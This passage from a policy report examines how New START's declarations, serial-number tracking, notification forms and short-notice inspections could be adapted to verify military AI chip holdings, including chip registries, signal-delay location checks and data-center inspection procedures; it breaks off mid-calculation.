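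### Stored chips and rented capacity

New START limited the number of empty launchers but not the number of missiles in storage, which had to be at declared facilities or in transit between them. The nearest equivalent of stored missiles is chips in storage, and that of empty launchers is halls with power and cooling but no chips. A compute data base should list both, because a government with both could add computing power much faster than one that still had to build a data center or order chips.

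The two treaties differed on missiles removed for maintenance. Under START, a missile removed from its silo still counted as in the silo if it stayed at the base and no other missile replaced it. Under New START, both the missile and the launcher became "non-deployed", and the owner had five days to notify the other side. The START rule would be more practical for chips, because some chips in a large data center are always out of service and reporting each one would produce thousands of useless notifications. The data base could count a chip's place in the rack as occupied unless it stayed empty for, say, 30 days.

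Rented capacity raises the same problem as bombers. If the parties counted only the chips in government use on a particular day, a ministry could pause its work that morning and declare zero. An attributed number would be harder to manipulate. For a hall set aside for the government, it could be every chip inside. For a share of a commercial data center, it could be the contract maximum or the ministry's peak use in the previous six months. The contract maximum is simpler, but some cloud contracts set no firm limit, which would leave only peak use.

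Peak use also has a drawback, because the figure would depend on the cloud company's billing records. A government could hide its use by renting through a front company or asking the cloud company to put the work under another customer's name.

Rented chips may also be abroad. New START prohibited basing strategic weapons outside the owner's territory, but armed forces already use data centers in other countries. The treaty's bomber rules suggest how to list this capacity. The parties recorded both the air base to which a bomber belonged and its current location, but counted it only at its own base. A compute entry could likewise list both the ministry that controls the chips and the location of the building, and count the chips once. The host country would also need to consent, since it might object to two other governments exchanging a list that includes the building.

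### An invented declaration

The following declaration, the state and its three sites are invented. The chip ratings come from the table above, and the megawatt figures cover only the power the chips would draw if all of them were running.

| Site (invented) | Chips | Standard chips | Megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army laboratory, 10,000 B200s | 10,000 | 22,500 | 10 |
| Intelligence data center, 30,000 A100s (5,000 in storage) | 30,000 | 9,300 | 12 |
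| Rented commercial hall, 20,000 H20s | 20,000 | 3,000 | 8 |
| Total | 60,000 | 34,800 | 30 |

The total is 3.48 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second. The intelligence data center has half the chips, but the army laboratory has 65 percent of the computing power, measured in standard chips. The rented hall has a small share by that measure, but it equals the army laboratory in memory speed, at 80,000 terabytes a second each.

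The unit matters even more when the holdings change. Suppose the intelligence agency replaces all 30,000 of its A100s with 8,000 B200s before the next declaration. The state's total falls from 60,000 chips to 38,000, and its power use falls from 30 megawatts to 26. Yet its total in standard chips rises by a quarter, from 34,800 to 43,500. If the two sides had agreed to publish only the number of chips, the state could announce a cut of more than a third while its training capacity grew.

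Leaving out stored chips would make less difference. In the original declaration, the 5,000 stored A100s count as 1,550 standard chips, so the installed total is 33,250. The state could publish that figure alongside the full total of 34,800, as New START's parties published separate totals for deployed weapons and for all launchers. If the army laboratory had an empty hall with five megawatts available for chips, it could hold another 5,000 B200s, or 11,250 standard chips, but neither total would include that capacity. A separate total for available power would show it.

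The rental rule has the largest effect on the number of chips declared. Suppose the commercial data center has 100,000 H20s, including the 20,000 in the government's hall. The state would report 40,000 chips if it declared only those it owned, and 140,000 if it had to include the whole building. Measured in standard chips, the range is much narrower, from 31,800 to 46,800, because each H20 counts as only a small fraction of a standard chip.

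## How were missiles identified and tracked, and could chips be?

A declaration starts to go out of date as soon as something moves. Under START and New START, owners numbered missiles so that inspectors could tell them apart, and each government notified the other when a missile changed place or status. AI chips already have serial numbers, so much of this system could be used for them too. The main difficulty is the number of chips. In a year, a single site with 100,000 chips might have to replace about four chips for every notification the United States and Russia together sent in a year.

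### Numbers on missiles

START required unique identifiers only on missiles for mobile launchers. Satellites can find a silo again because it doesn't move, but a missile on a truck can be anywhere in a large area of forest and looks like every other missile of its type. The U.S. State Department's *Protocol on Notifications*, the treaty's text on the subject, gave each side 30 days after START took effect to list the identifier and location of every missile for mobile launchers, or its destination if it was in transit. The U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Notifications* explains that the two sides exchanged this list separately because the treaty data base had no category for identifiers.

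New START extended identifiers to every ICBM, SLBM and heavy bomber and included them in the database. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, each owner used its own technology and chose the size of the characters, but could not change a number after declaring it. The United States planned to use the tail numbers already on its bombers. On a missile, the number generally went on the first stage. A launch canister hides that stage, so the owner repeated the number on the canister. For a missile in a silo or submarine, the owner repeated it on or near the launcher. Inspectors read the number from a spot their escorts chose.

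These numbers were useful because they linked one sighting of a missile to the next, but they were easy to copy. Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, had developed a tag of clear adhesive and reflective flakes whose random pattern is very hard to reproduce, but neither treaty required anything like it. A state could have painted one number on two missiles, but it would have gained little. The spare missile would still have had to stay away from every place inspectors might visit, and a missile kept away from those places doesn't need a number.

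### Notices and deadlines

Both treaties required each side to update the whole database every six months, within 30 days of the end of each period. Between updates, a side had five days to report any change in the data. New START exempted changes in missiles' warhead counts from the five-day rule, so those figures could be up to seven months old. A compute declaration could similarly exempt changes in the software the chips are running.

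START had more detailed rules for movements than New START, with 17 paragraphs on them compared with six. If a truck-mounted launcher moved to another base under START, its owner gave at least 24 hours' notice of departure and reported the arrival within 48 hours. The arrival notice included a position for at least every fourth day of any travel outside the normal deployment area. For a missile in storage, START required no advance notice, only a report within 48 hours after the move ended. New START required 48 hours' warning before a solid-fuel missile left its plant, which was especially useful because the treaty had dropped the permanent foreign monitors at plant gates.

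The messages went through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the two governments agreed to set up in 1987. One is in the State Department in Washington and the other in the Defense Ministry in Moscow. Every notice used Greenwich Mean Time and a fixed form. If a notice was unclear, the receiving side could ask about it through the same channel, and the sender had to clarify. Either side could also send a free-form message about anything the forms didn't cover. The United States and China have no such system for compute. The AI incident channel they agreed to create in September 2026 could perhaps carry routine notices later, if both governments wanted it to.

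START let a party suspend its notices during an "operational dispersal", when it spread its forces out in a crisis so that an enemy could not destroy them together. Notices of missile launches continued under a separate 1988 agreement. Armed forces might want a similar exception for compute, since a sudden rise in rented capacity could reveal preparations for an operation, but the exception would withhold the information when the other side most wanted it.

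### One missile's record

Every New START notice had a code. The hypothetical code RNC/SOA 16-0412/9, for example, would identify the 412th notice that Russia sent in 2016, in format 9. The U.S. Department of Defense has published the blank notice forms, which the table uses to follow a hypothetical missile from the Russian plant at Votkinsk.

| Event | Format | Main information in the notice |
|---|---|---|
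| Missile is about to leave the plant | 9 | Type, identifier, plant, date of exit |
| It arrives at a base and goes into storage | 3 | Identifier, location, new total there, date |
| Crew loads it into a launcher | 3 | Change from non-deployed to deployed |
| Crew takes it out for repair | 3 | Change from deployed to non-deployed |
| Russia plans to destroy it | 21 | Identifier, place, planned starting date |
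| Work begins | 22 | Date and procedure |
| Work ends | 23 | Date and, where it applies, coordinates of the viewing site |

If the crew put the missile back after the repair, Russia would send another format 3. Over a service life of 20 years, Russia might send about ten notices about this missile. The missile's number would also appear in each full update, so American analysts could check the notices against the new list. If Russia fired the missile in a test instead of scrapping it, Russia would first send a format 15 with the planned date, the launch area and the area where the reentry vehicles would land. After the launch, it would send a format 3 to remove the missile from the data base.

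Most of these forms would work for chips with small changes, since a chip also leaves a factory, arrives at a site, goes into a machine, comes out and eventually goes to a scrapyard. The factory-exit notice is the hardest to adapt. Satellites can show a missile leaving Votkinsk, but a box of processors looks like any other freight. The chip's maker would also have to create the first record, because a chip usually has no government owner when it leaves the factory. New START had a form for moving missiles between countries, format 7, because the United States shares its Trident missiles with Britain. With chips, such transfers would often be routine, since many countries would buy them from abroad.

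### Identifying a chip

A leading AI chip typically has a printed serial number on its board or module and an electronic one that software can read. An owner can fake the printed number by replacing the label and the electronic one by changing the software that reports it. A secret key inside the chip is much harder to fake. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware, notes that Nvidia fuses such a key into the H100 during manufacture. An inspector would send the chip a random number, the chip would sign it with the key, and the inspector would check the signature against the maker's record. The inspector would send a new number each time, so a recording of an old answer would not work.

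Nvidia built this feature to reassure cloud customers about security. A state that owns the chip is a stronger opponent than a dishonest cloud user, because it can take chips apart in a laboratory for as long as it likes. Ansari thinks that developers could soon build on the commercial version but that a version able to resist a state still needs research.

Another candidate is the physical unclonable function, which identifies a chip by tiny differences between circuits from the same production line. Each chip responds slightly differently to the same electrical test, and its maker couldn't deliberately make a second chip with the same responses. The function is the electronic equivalent of Sandia's reflective flakes. According to Ansari, researchers still have to establish how secure and practical it would be for a chip registry.

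Key-based identifiers also depend on an honest maker. If China declared Huawei chips, the United States would have to rely on keys that Huawei had issued, and the Chinese government could order the company to put the same key in two chips. China would have the same worry about Nvidia. If physical unclonable functions prove reliable enough, inspectors could reduce the problem by taking their own measurements of a sample of chips when the owner first registers them.

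A compute declaration probably needs stronger identifiers than the missile treaties had. Dummy missiles are bulky and would have counted against the owner's limits, whereas circuit boards are small and a data center throws away thousands of broken ones. If inspectors could check only printed numbers, a ministry could fill a declared room with broken boards and run the real chips elsewhere. This would be much harder if inspectors could choose a few hundred chips at random and send each one a challenge that a broken board couldn't answer.

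### Who keeps the list

Nearly all the plans that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a chip registry, and six of the eight include production tracking. The fullest version of a registry would follow each chip from fabrication to destruction. Ansari rates registries as feasible in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen plants made advanced chips in 2023. Investigators can already use customs data to find suspicious trade routes, but those data show flows of goods and cannot identify a particular chip in a particular building.

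No public international registry of AI chips existed in late 2026, but companies keep their own records. Two sources told Reuters that Alphabet, Google's parent, tracks the location of its AI chips across all its data centers to guard against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips in different places. These systems show that an owner can track large numbers of chips, but they don't give a rival government any reason to believe the owner's records.

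A registry is more useful when its entries come from two independent sources. An investigator can then compare, for example, the maker's record of a sale with the ministry's record of a delivery. START allowed little of this cross-checking because each state reported its own production. TSMC, as a third party, would have records of the chips it makes that neither the buyer nor its rival could easily alter. However, China might not accept Taiwanese or American company records as neutral, and it increasingly makes its own chips.

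In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects governments to find new production considerably easier to track than chips already sold. Smuggled chips are especially hard to trace because they leave few formal records. Barnett also warns that states may refuse to let anyone track the chips in sensitive military data centers. If they refuse, a declaration of military AI compute would contain little.

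### Finding a chip by signal delay

The method that lawmakers discuss most can check roughly where a chip is without a visit. A server at a known location sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

distance ≤ 300 km × (delay in milliseconds) ÷ 2.

If a server in Washington gets a reply from a chip in 4 milliseconds, the chip must be within 600 kilometers. It can't be in Beijing, some 11,000 kilometers away, because a round trip would take at least 73 milliseconds. In practice the limit is tighter, since light in a fiber cable travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Replies to several servers narrow the area further.

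An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer unless someone copies the chip's key into another device near the server. The location check therefore depends on how well the chip protects its key. Ansari cites other researchers' estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. Dorsey (2026) writes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have already demonstrated the method on H100s. Ansari considers a software version feasible in the near term, but says one that strongly resists tampering needs more research.

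According to TechSpot, the former engineer Tim Fist told reporters that the method can show which country a chip is in. That is enough to catch many smuggled chips, but much too coarse to confirm an entry in a START-style data base, which gives coordinates to the nearest 1.85 kilometers or so. Light takes about 12 microseconds to make a round trip over that distance. If a chip or a network switch takes one extra millisecond to respond, the calculated limit on the chip's distance moves by 150 kilometers, so the method couldn't distinguish an army laboratory from a bank's data center in the same city.

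A more basic difficulty is that many classified networks at military sites have no internet connection, and security officers are unlikely to open one so that a foreign server can send messages to the chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposes mandatory location checks, argues that they would add new weaknesses even to commercial chips. The other government could instead put a timing device next to the chips, but it would need permission to install the device and some way to stop the owner from interfering with it. The method would then lose its main advantage over an inspection.

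### US law on chip location

In mid-November 2026, the United States had no law requiring AI chips to report their location, though Congress was close to deciding on one. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop chips from reaching China illegally. A House committee approved it 42 to 0 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*), and its supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that a package of amendments to the Senate's version would include it. By mid-October, the full House had passed its defense bill, while the available Senate text was still the committee's (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). On 18 November, negotiators were still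 working on the chip provisions and expected to release a final text in December (Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year, instead of the original bill's 180 days, to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips. The department would choose the mechanism, which could be signals from the chip or periodic inspections at the buyer's premises. Rehman objects to the longer deadline and to "periodic" inspections, since a smuggler with enough warning could move incriminating items off the site before the inspectors arrived.

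Industry has argued about whether chips could do this. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who has designed chips and supports the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarizes his account, which Nvidia has not confirmed. Independent experts told Reuters in 2025 that Nvidia's chips already had much of the technology. Foster is probably right about country-level checks, given the demonstrations on H100s.

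The part of the bill most relevant to a military declaration would allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to record the location and user of every exported chip that the law covers. Rehman wants to make this record compulsory because it could later help verify a treaty. It would be a considerable start on a registry, but it would leave out chips in the United States, including the Pentagon's. A Chinese official could reasonably describe it as surveillance of other countries. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over possible tracking functions in the H20 chip, so Beijing would probably resist a treaty that relied on a tracking system under American control.

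### How many notices would chips generate?

By early 2023, the United States and Russia had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications under New START, according to the State Department. That is about 2,100 a year, or six a day, for the two countries combined. In September 2022 they had a total of 1,559 launchers and heavy bombers, so the average was fewer than one and a half notifications a year per launcher or bomber, even counting notifications about inspections and stored missiles.

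Meta published failure figures for a large group of AI chips in its 2024 paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. The company trained a model on 16,384 H100s and recorded what interrupted the work over 54 days. It attributed 148 interruptions to faulty chips and 72 to faults in the chips' memory. If each of those 220 faults had required a new chip, the yearly failure rate would be

(220 ÷ 16,384) × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 9.1 percent.

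At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would replace about 9,100 a year, or 25 a day. With one notice for each replacement, the site would send more than four times as many notices a year as the United States and Russia did under New START, and would pass their twelve-year total before the end of its third year. New START notices had serial numbers of at most four digits, which restarted each January, so two sites of this size would use up a year's numbers by the middle of July.

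The true figure could be well below 9,100, because Meta counted interruptions rather than replacements, and technicians can clear some faults by restarting a chip. But even a quarter of that, about 2,300 a year, would slightly exceed New START's yearly average. Other factors raise the number. In Nvidia's 72-chip racks, four chips share a tray, and a technician may replace the whole tray when one fails. The repaired tray may later return to a different rack with three old chips and one new one. Replacing outdated chips after four years would add about 25,000 a year, although those replacements usually come in large groups.

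At Meta's failure rate of 9.1 percent a year, a chip would fail and require a notice about once in eleven years, while each launcher or bomber accounted for more than one notice a year. The total would still be large because there are so many chips. If governments applied the same rule to all 20.2 million leading AI chips in the world, they would receive 1.8 million notices a year, or about 5,000 a day.

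### Reducing the load

Identifiers could go on servers or racks instead of individual chips. The site's 100,000 chips would fill 12,500 servers at eight chips each, or about 1,390 racks at 72 chips each. That is fewer racks than the 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers that START allowed each side. New START similarly required owners to repeat a missile's number on its canister, so that inspectors could read it without opening the canister.

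Rack numbers are a weak safeguard because an owner can change what is inside a rack. A ministry could take 72 working chips out of a numbered rack, put in broken ones and run the working chips in a secret building. Its declared total would not fall at first, because the rack would still count as full. But when the ministry later scrapped the rack, it could remove 72 chips from the list while the working ones kept running elsewhere. Inspectors could guard against this by checking individual chips when a rack arrives and when it leaves for good, with a few random checks in between. The registry would still hold every chip's number, but the routine notices would refer only to racks.

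Reporting in batches reduces the load further and needs hardly any change to the treaty forms. New START's format 3 had room for several changes in one notice, each with its own location and list of identifiers. Under START, a party also sent only one notice for an event that affected many entries. If the site reported every five days, it would list about 125 replaced chips in each notice and send 73 notices a year instead of 9,100. A ministry with 40 sites could report the changes at all of them in one message. The 125 entries would fill a few printed pages, and a computer could compare them with the old list in well under a second.

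Reporting changes in batches leaves the list slightly wrong most of the time. Just before each report, about 125 of the 100,000 entries would be out of date, or 0.125 percent. With monthly reports, about 750 would be. Under the missile treaties, a single missile in the wrong place was a violation. The same rule for chips would put every honest data center in breach, so the parties would have to allow a small margin of error, and a dishonest owner might use all of it. A margin of half a percent at this site would be 500 chips, enough for a useful small cluster. It would be safer to require the owner to update the list when inspectors arrive and then explain each remaining difference.

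The parties could also drop some notices, such as those for moves within a declared site, which matter much less than arrivals and departures. If failed chips went to a storeroom on the site, the owner could report only shipments entering or leaving. With one shipment in and one out each week, the owner would then file 104 notices a year, regardless of how often chips moved within the site.

Each server could automatically send a list of its chips to a central computer every night, as commercial monitoring software already allows, so clerks would not have to compile it. At a classified site, the data could pass through a one-way link, or an official could carry a file out on a disk after a security check. The owner would still control the software that wrote the list and could falsify it. Signed answers from the chips would make false entries harder, but the other side would have to trust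 the keys. A nightly record of which chips were running might also reveal when an intelligence agency was busy, so the file should include chip identifiers and locations but not activity.

Automation doesn't show whether a chip reported as broken really is broken. Suppose 6 percent of the site's 100,000 chips fail each year and the ministry reports 9 percent. It could remove 3,000 working chips from the list every year, and the claim would look normal beside Meta's figures. START required an owner who wrote off a damaged missile to describe how the damage happened. Under New START, the pieces of a scrapped bomber had to stay where satellites could see them for 60 days. Data centers would need a similar rule that kept failed chips in a locked room, and on the list, until inspectors had watched them being shredded. Inspectors can't identify a dead chip electronically, so they would check its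 printed number and open a sample of the packages to make sure they weren't empty. The owner could not return those chips to the maker under warranty unless the other side agreed to accept the maker's receipt instead.

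## How did inspectors check the declarations, and could they check a military data center?

Under START and New START, each government declared its own weapons, so the treaties let the other government send inspectors to its bases at short notice to look for false entries. Similar visits could show whether the chips in a military data center match a declaration.

### START's inspections and New START's two types

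START provided for nine kinds of inspection. Inspectors checked the first data exchange, the later updates and any newly declared facility. They counted the reentry vehicles on missiles and checked mobile missiles after dispersal exercises. Other inspections confirmed that a side had converted or destroyed weapons, had closed a facility, or was not misusing one it had closed earlier. The ninth kind covered sites suspected of secretly making mobile missiles. Each side also exhibited its new types of weapon, and foreign monitors permanently watched the gates of certain missile plants.

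According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, START allowed 28 short-notice inspections a year, while New START allowed 18. Ten of the 18 were Type One inspections, at bases for deployed missiles and bombers. The other eight were Type Two inspections, at places such as storage depots, repair shops, test ranges and closed facilities, or at sites where the owner had converted or destroyed weapons. A Type One visit combined a check of the base's data with a count of reentry vehicles, which had taken two visits under START. Counting each Type One visit as two brings New START's total to 28, although inspectors went to fewer places in a year. Russia also had far fewer facilities to inspect by the time of New START.

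### A visit to a missile base

According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the United States had to give at least 32 hours' notice before a team landed at one of two Russian airports to inspect a base with missiles in silos. The notice did not name the base. The team had up to ten members, all from a list Russia had already reviewed, and Russian escorts examined their equipment when they arrived.

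The team leader named the base within four hours of landing. Starting an hour later, Russia could not remove missiles or any container large enough to hold one from the base, open silo doors, or start work on reentry vehicles. Russia had 24 hours to get the team to the base and had to say how many of the base's deployed missiles were present. If fewer than half were, the Americans could choose another base or go home without using up one of their ten visits.

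At the base, the escorts had an hour to brief the team. They handed over a site diagram and a written list of how many reentry vehicles each deployed missile carried. The team leader then chose one missile to inspect, so Russia had to commit to a number for every missile before it knew which one the Americans would check.

At the silo, inspectors used a satellite receiver to compare the silo's coordinates with those in the data base. They watched the silo opening from within 50 meters while the crew removed the missile's front section, which holds the reentry vehicles. They could follow the front section to a separate room, search the room for spare reentry vehicles, and then seal or watch its exits. The crew could cover the reentry vehicles out of the inspectors' sight, using covers the inspectors had already seen. Each inspector then had up to 15 minutes to count the covered shapes from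 within five meters.

Missiles could also carry decoys or ballast, which did not count as warheads. Russia had to satisfy the inspectors that such an object was not nuclear, and could use a neutron detector to do so. The inspectors measured the background radiation at least 50 meters from the missile, then took two readings close to the object and compared their average with a threshold calculated from the background. This was enough to show whether the object was nuclear, and it revealed little about how a nearby warhead was built.

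The inspectors had up to 24 hours to check the rest of the base, where they could read the unique identifiers on stored missiles and open an empty silo. Only the escorts could take photographs, at the inspectors' request.

### How many inspections took place

Each side carried out all 18 of its permitted inspections in 2011, according to the U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). Fedasiuk (2018), in *U.S., Russia Meet New START Limits*, gives a running total of 252 by February 2018, or 36 a year for seven years. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reported that each side made only two inspections in 2020 before the pandemic stopped them. Adding two more years at 36 inspections each, plus those four, gives 328, the total the State Department later published.

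These visits checked only a small sample of warheads. The Congressional Research Service explains that the parties never meant to count them all. They wanted anyone who loaded extra warheads to run the risk that inspectors would pick that missile. If one in ten of a country's missiles had carried an extra warhead, ten visits with one missile checked at each would have found at least one of them with a probability of

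1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 65 percent.

A smaller violation would probably have gone undetected for years. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) acknowledges that even full inspections and data would have left some uncertainty about Russia's exact number of warheads in 2024.

### Closing a site to inspectors

New START let a party temporarily exempt a facility from inspection in exceptional circumstances. The American analysis of the treaty gives the examples of an air base supporting a military operation and a site damaged by a natural disaster. According to the analysis, both sides agreed that exemptions should be infrequent and that the clause was for operations unrelated to the US–Russian nuclear relationship. The party claiming the exemption had to explain its reason through diplomatic channels but did not need the other side's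 consent.

Russia used the clause in August 2022 to withdraw its strategic facilities from inspection. Russia's *Foreign Ministry statement regarding the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2023) called this a temporary step that the treaty allowed. It argued that American sanctions kept Russian inspectors from working in the United States, which gave Washington a one-sided advantage. The United States replied that Russian inspectors had visas and usable air routes, and found that Russia had misused the clause. The American position is stronger, at least on the American account of what the negotiators agreed, because a dispute over flights and visas does not resemble a flooded base.

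Armed forces would want a similar clause for data centers, and they could invoke it far more often, because an intelligence data center supports some operation nearly every day, while an air base supports a particular operation for a few months. A compute agreement could limit exemptions to, say, a tenth of a state's declared chips for 90 days, and give the other side an extra visit afterward. It could also treat refusal itself as a violation, which Baker and colleagues mention as an approach for AI agreements in general.

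### The dispute over converted launchers and bombers

The longest-running complaint about New START concerned weapons that inspectors could see. The United States had converted 56 launch tubes on its Trident submarines and 41 B-52H bombers so that they no longer counted under the treaty. In February 2018, when the treaty's limits took effect, Russia's Foreign Ministry said it could not confirm the conversions, TASS reported. The United States had declared 800 launchers and bombers, the maximum allowed, and would have had 897 if the converted ones had counted.

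The 56 tubes were on 14 submarines, four on each. The US Navy reportedly removed the gas generators that push a missile out of the tube and bolted the hatches shut. Russia objected that the Navy could reverse this work. If the Navy did so and loaded each tube with a Trident II missile carrying eight warheads, the United States would gain 448 deployed warheads.

American officials answered that the treaty did not require conversions to be permanent. They had exhibited converted tubes and bombers, and Russian inspectors could return to check that these still could not launch missiles or carry nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service supports part of this answer, saying that a party might have to demonstrate its procedure but the other party had no right to reject it. Yet the treaty also required that the other side be able to confirm the result, without specifying what would happen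 if it couldn't. Russia therefore had good reason to complain about how negotiators drafted the rule, but weak grounds for calling the conversions a violation.

The dispute went to the Bilateral Consultative Commission, which normally met twice a year in private. It had no judge, and both sides had to agree to any decision. Russia told American lawmakers that it had been unable to verify the Trident conversions since 2015, according to *Russia Claims US Violating Treaty Over 'Unverified' B-52 Bombers, Missiles* (2019). The two governments reportedly considered issuing a joint statement that they disagreed, but never did. In September 2019, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said that Russia had given Washington its ideas for a solution (Interfax, *Moscow ready to discuss with U.S. different solutions to New START issue*, 2019). After the commission met that November, the State Department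 said only that the delegations had discussed "practical issues", according to the Arms Control Association.

The commission never settled the Trident dispute. Bugos (2023), in *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*, reports that by February 2023 Russia was accusing the United States of a "material breach". Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, conclude from the collapse of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles that governments should take such complaints to their commission early and in private, before public accusations harden their positions. The Trident case suggests that privacy isn't enough, because the two sides met privately for years and neither had to accept a compromise.

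Chips would cause similar arguments. A ministry might say it had removed 10,000 chips from military use by locking their software or lending them to a university. Inspectors could see the chips and still disagree about whether they counted. Negotiators could avoid much of this by requiring every working chip to stay on the list until its owner destroyed it or transferred it to a declared civilian owner. If they wanted to allow conversions, they would need to agree on the exact procedure beforehand or name someone to rule on disputes.

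### How the treaties compare with others

START and New START scored highest of the 31 arms control agreements compared in *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026), with 58.69 and 56.84 points out of 100. The 1987 INF Treaty scored 53.74, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran 48.82, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no agreed system of inspections, 18.82. Wan and colleagues made the comparison during a two-day research event in April 2026, using a database from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre.

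They combined six features of each agreement:

- the number of verification mechanisms
- how much access inspectors have
- whether inspectors are independent of the parties
- whether inspections happen automatically or the host can delay or refuse them
- provisions on national technical means
- how many phases of a weapon's life the mechanisms cover

The number of mechanisms and the depth of access each have a weight of 2.0. Automatic inspections and coverage of the weapon's life each have 1.5, and the other two features have lower weights. Wan and colleagues chose these weights themselves, and their online tool lets users try others.

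The scores can separate treaties with detailed inspections from those with almost none, but they can't support finer distinctions, such as the gap of less than two points between START and New START. None of the six features measures how many inspections took place or whether the parties obeyed the rules. New START would score the same for 2011, when the two sides made 36 visits, as for 2024, when they made none.

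Wan and colleagues attribute the high scores of US–Soviet treaties to the danger of the weapons and to political symmetry, since each side had the motive and the means to demand thorough checks from the other. They expect AI agreements to rely on lighter measures, such as reporting, because states would resist deep access to AI systems and training data. This concern applies less to a declaration of chips, because inspectors would not need to see any model or data.

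### A visit to a military data center

A hypothetical military data center might hold 1,000 racks of 72 B200 chips each, or 72,000 chips. Most of the New START timetable would work there. The inspecting side would give 32 hours' notice and name the site after landing, and a freeze on moving hardware would begin an hour later. The freeze would have to cover single boards and trays as well as whole racks, because a technician can pull out a tray in minutes. The inspectors would probably be employees of the rival government. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) found that bilateral treaties relied on the parties' own inspectors 95 percent of the time.

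The host would have more than a day between learning which site would be inspected and letting the inspectors in. It could use that time to move secret work elsewhere, erase memory and switch off screens. This would ruin a check on what the chips had been doing but barely affect a check on whether they were there. Replacing several thousand missing chips in a day, under a freeze and with satellites monitoring the roads, would be much harder.

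A site diagram of the rooms that could hold chips would be most useful to an attacker if it also showed where the power lines and cooling pipes entered. The host could leave out pipes, cables and guard posts, since inspectors don't need them to find the racks. Inspectors would still need to look into rooms not shown on the diagram, in case the host had left out one that could hold chips.

**Covered equipment.** An expert walking between the racks might be able to tell from the cabling whether the owner built the site to train one large model or to serve many separate users. Encryption devices could show which networks the site connects to. To limit this, the host could cover cables, switches and storage with cloth, leaving only the rack numbers and chip trays visible. Inspectors would look under the edges of a cover or feel its outline only where it could hide another rack.

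Governments have accepted such precautions before. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets the host of a short-notice "challenge" inspection shroud sensitive equipment, log off computers, and ask inspectors to choose a random sample of rooms instead of entering them all. But no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so these rules have had little testing in the situation most relevant to a military data center. New START's covers are better evidence, because inspectors worked with them for nine years.

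The inspectors would open the chosen racks and compare the serial numbers on the chips with the declared list. To keep a rival from tracing its purchases, the owner could declare hashes in place of most of the numbers. A hash is a fixed-length code that a computer calculates from text and that nobody can practically reverse. Serial numbers follow patterns, though, so a rival could guess them and test each guess. The owner would therefore add a long random number to each serial number before calculating the hash.

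During the visit, the owner would reveal the serial number and the random number for each chosen chip. Inspectors would recalculate the hash and check whether it matched the one declared months earlier. If they did this for one chip in each of 60 racks, they would learn 60 serial numbers but not the other 71,940. Programmers have used this technique for decades, and it needs no new hardware. However, the rival could no longer compare the whole list with chip makers' sales records.

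**Signed answers.** Inspectors would also challenge each chosen chip to sign a random number, which a broken board can't do. The host would not want inspectors to plug in their own device, because it could plant malicious software or copy data left in memory. The host's operator could instead erase the rack, restart it and type in the inspectors' number. The operator would first have to disconnect the rack from the network, which would reassure the host that no data could leak out and prevent a broken board from passing the number to a working chip in another building. The test's reliability would still depend on how well the chip protects its signing key.

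**Power readings.** At full load, the 72 chips in a rack draw up to 72 kilowatts. A meter on the rack's supply could show whether the rack draws about that much while running an agreed test program. A rack of dead boards would fail this test unless the owner had hidden an electric heater in it, so the reading is useful only alongside the signed answers. Measuring the whole site at once would require stopping every secret job.

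A power record covering several months would be more sensitive, since it could suggest whether an intelligence agency was training a model. The host could limit the reading to the test itself and have the meter display only a pass or a fail. To help both sides trust the device, they could adapt New START's rules for neutron detectors. If the inspectors supplied the detectors, the host first received a set to examine. It could also partly dismantle the sets to be stored at the airport before they went into tamper-proof containers.

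Most of what the visit needs therefore already exists: escorts, covers, cameras that only the host may use, sealed lists and ordinary power meters. The two governments would still have to try the whole procedure at a site that does no secret work. They could model this trial on New START's exhibitions, where each side showed the other what a new or converted weapon looked like before inspectors had to recognize one at a base.

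Staffing would be manageable too, because a team that opens racks and reads numbers mainly needs hardware technicians and electricians. Hiring senior AI engineers would be harder. Andersson Sundén and colleagues warn that these engineers may earn $500,000 to $3 million a year, while international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000.

### How many racks to check

If chip makers' records showed that a state had bought 72,000 chips, it would have to account for all of them, so it might fill some racks with broken boards and run the working chips elsewhere.

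Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 racks are false in this way, and that inspectors check 60 racks chosen at random. The chance that they miss every false rack is the number of ways to choose 60 racks from the 950 genuine ones, divided by the number of ways to choose 60 from all 1,000. This works out as

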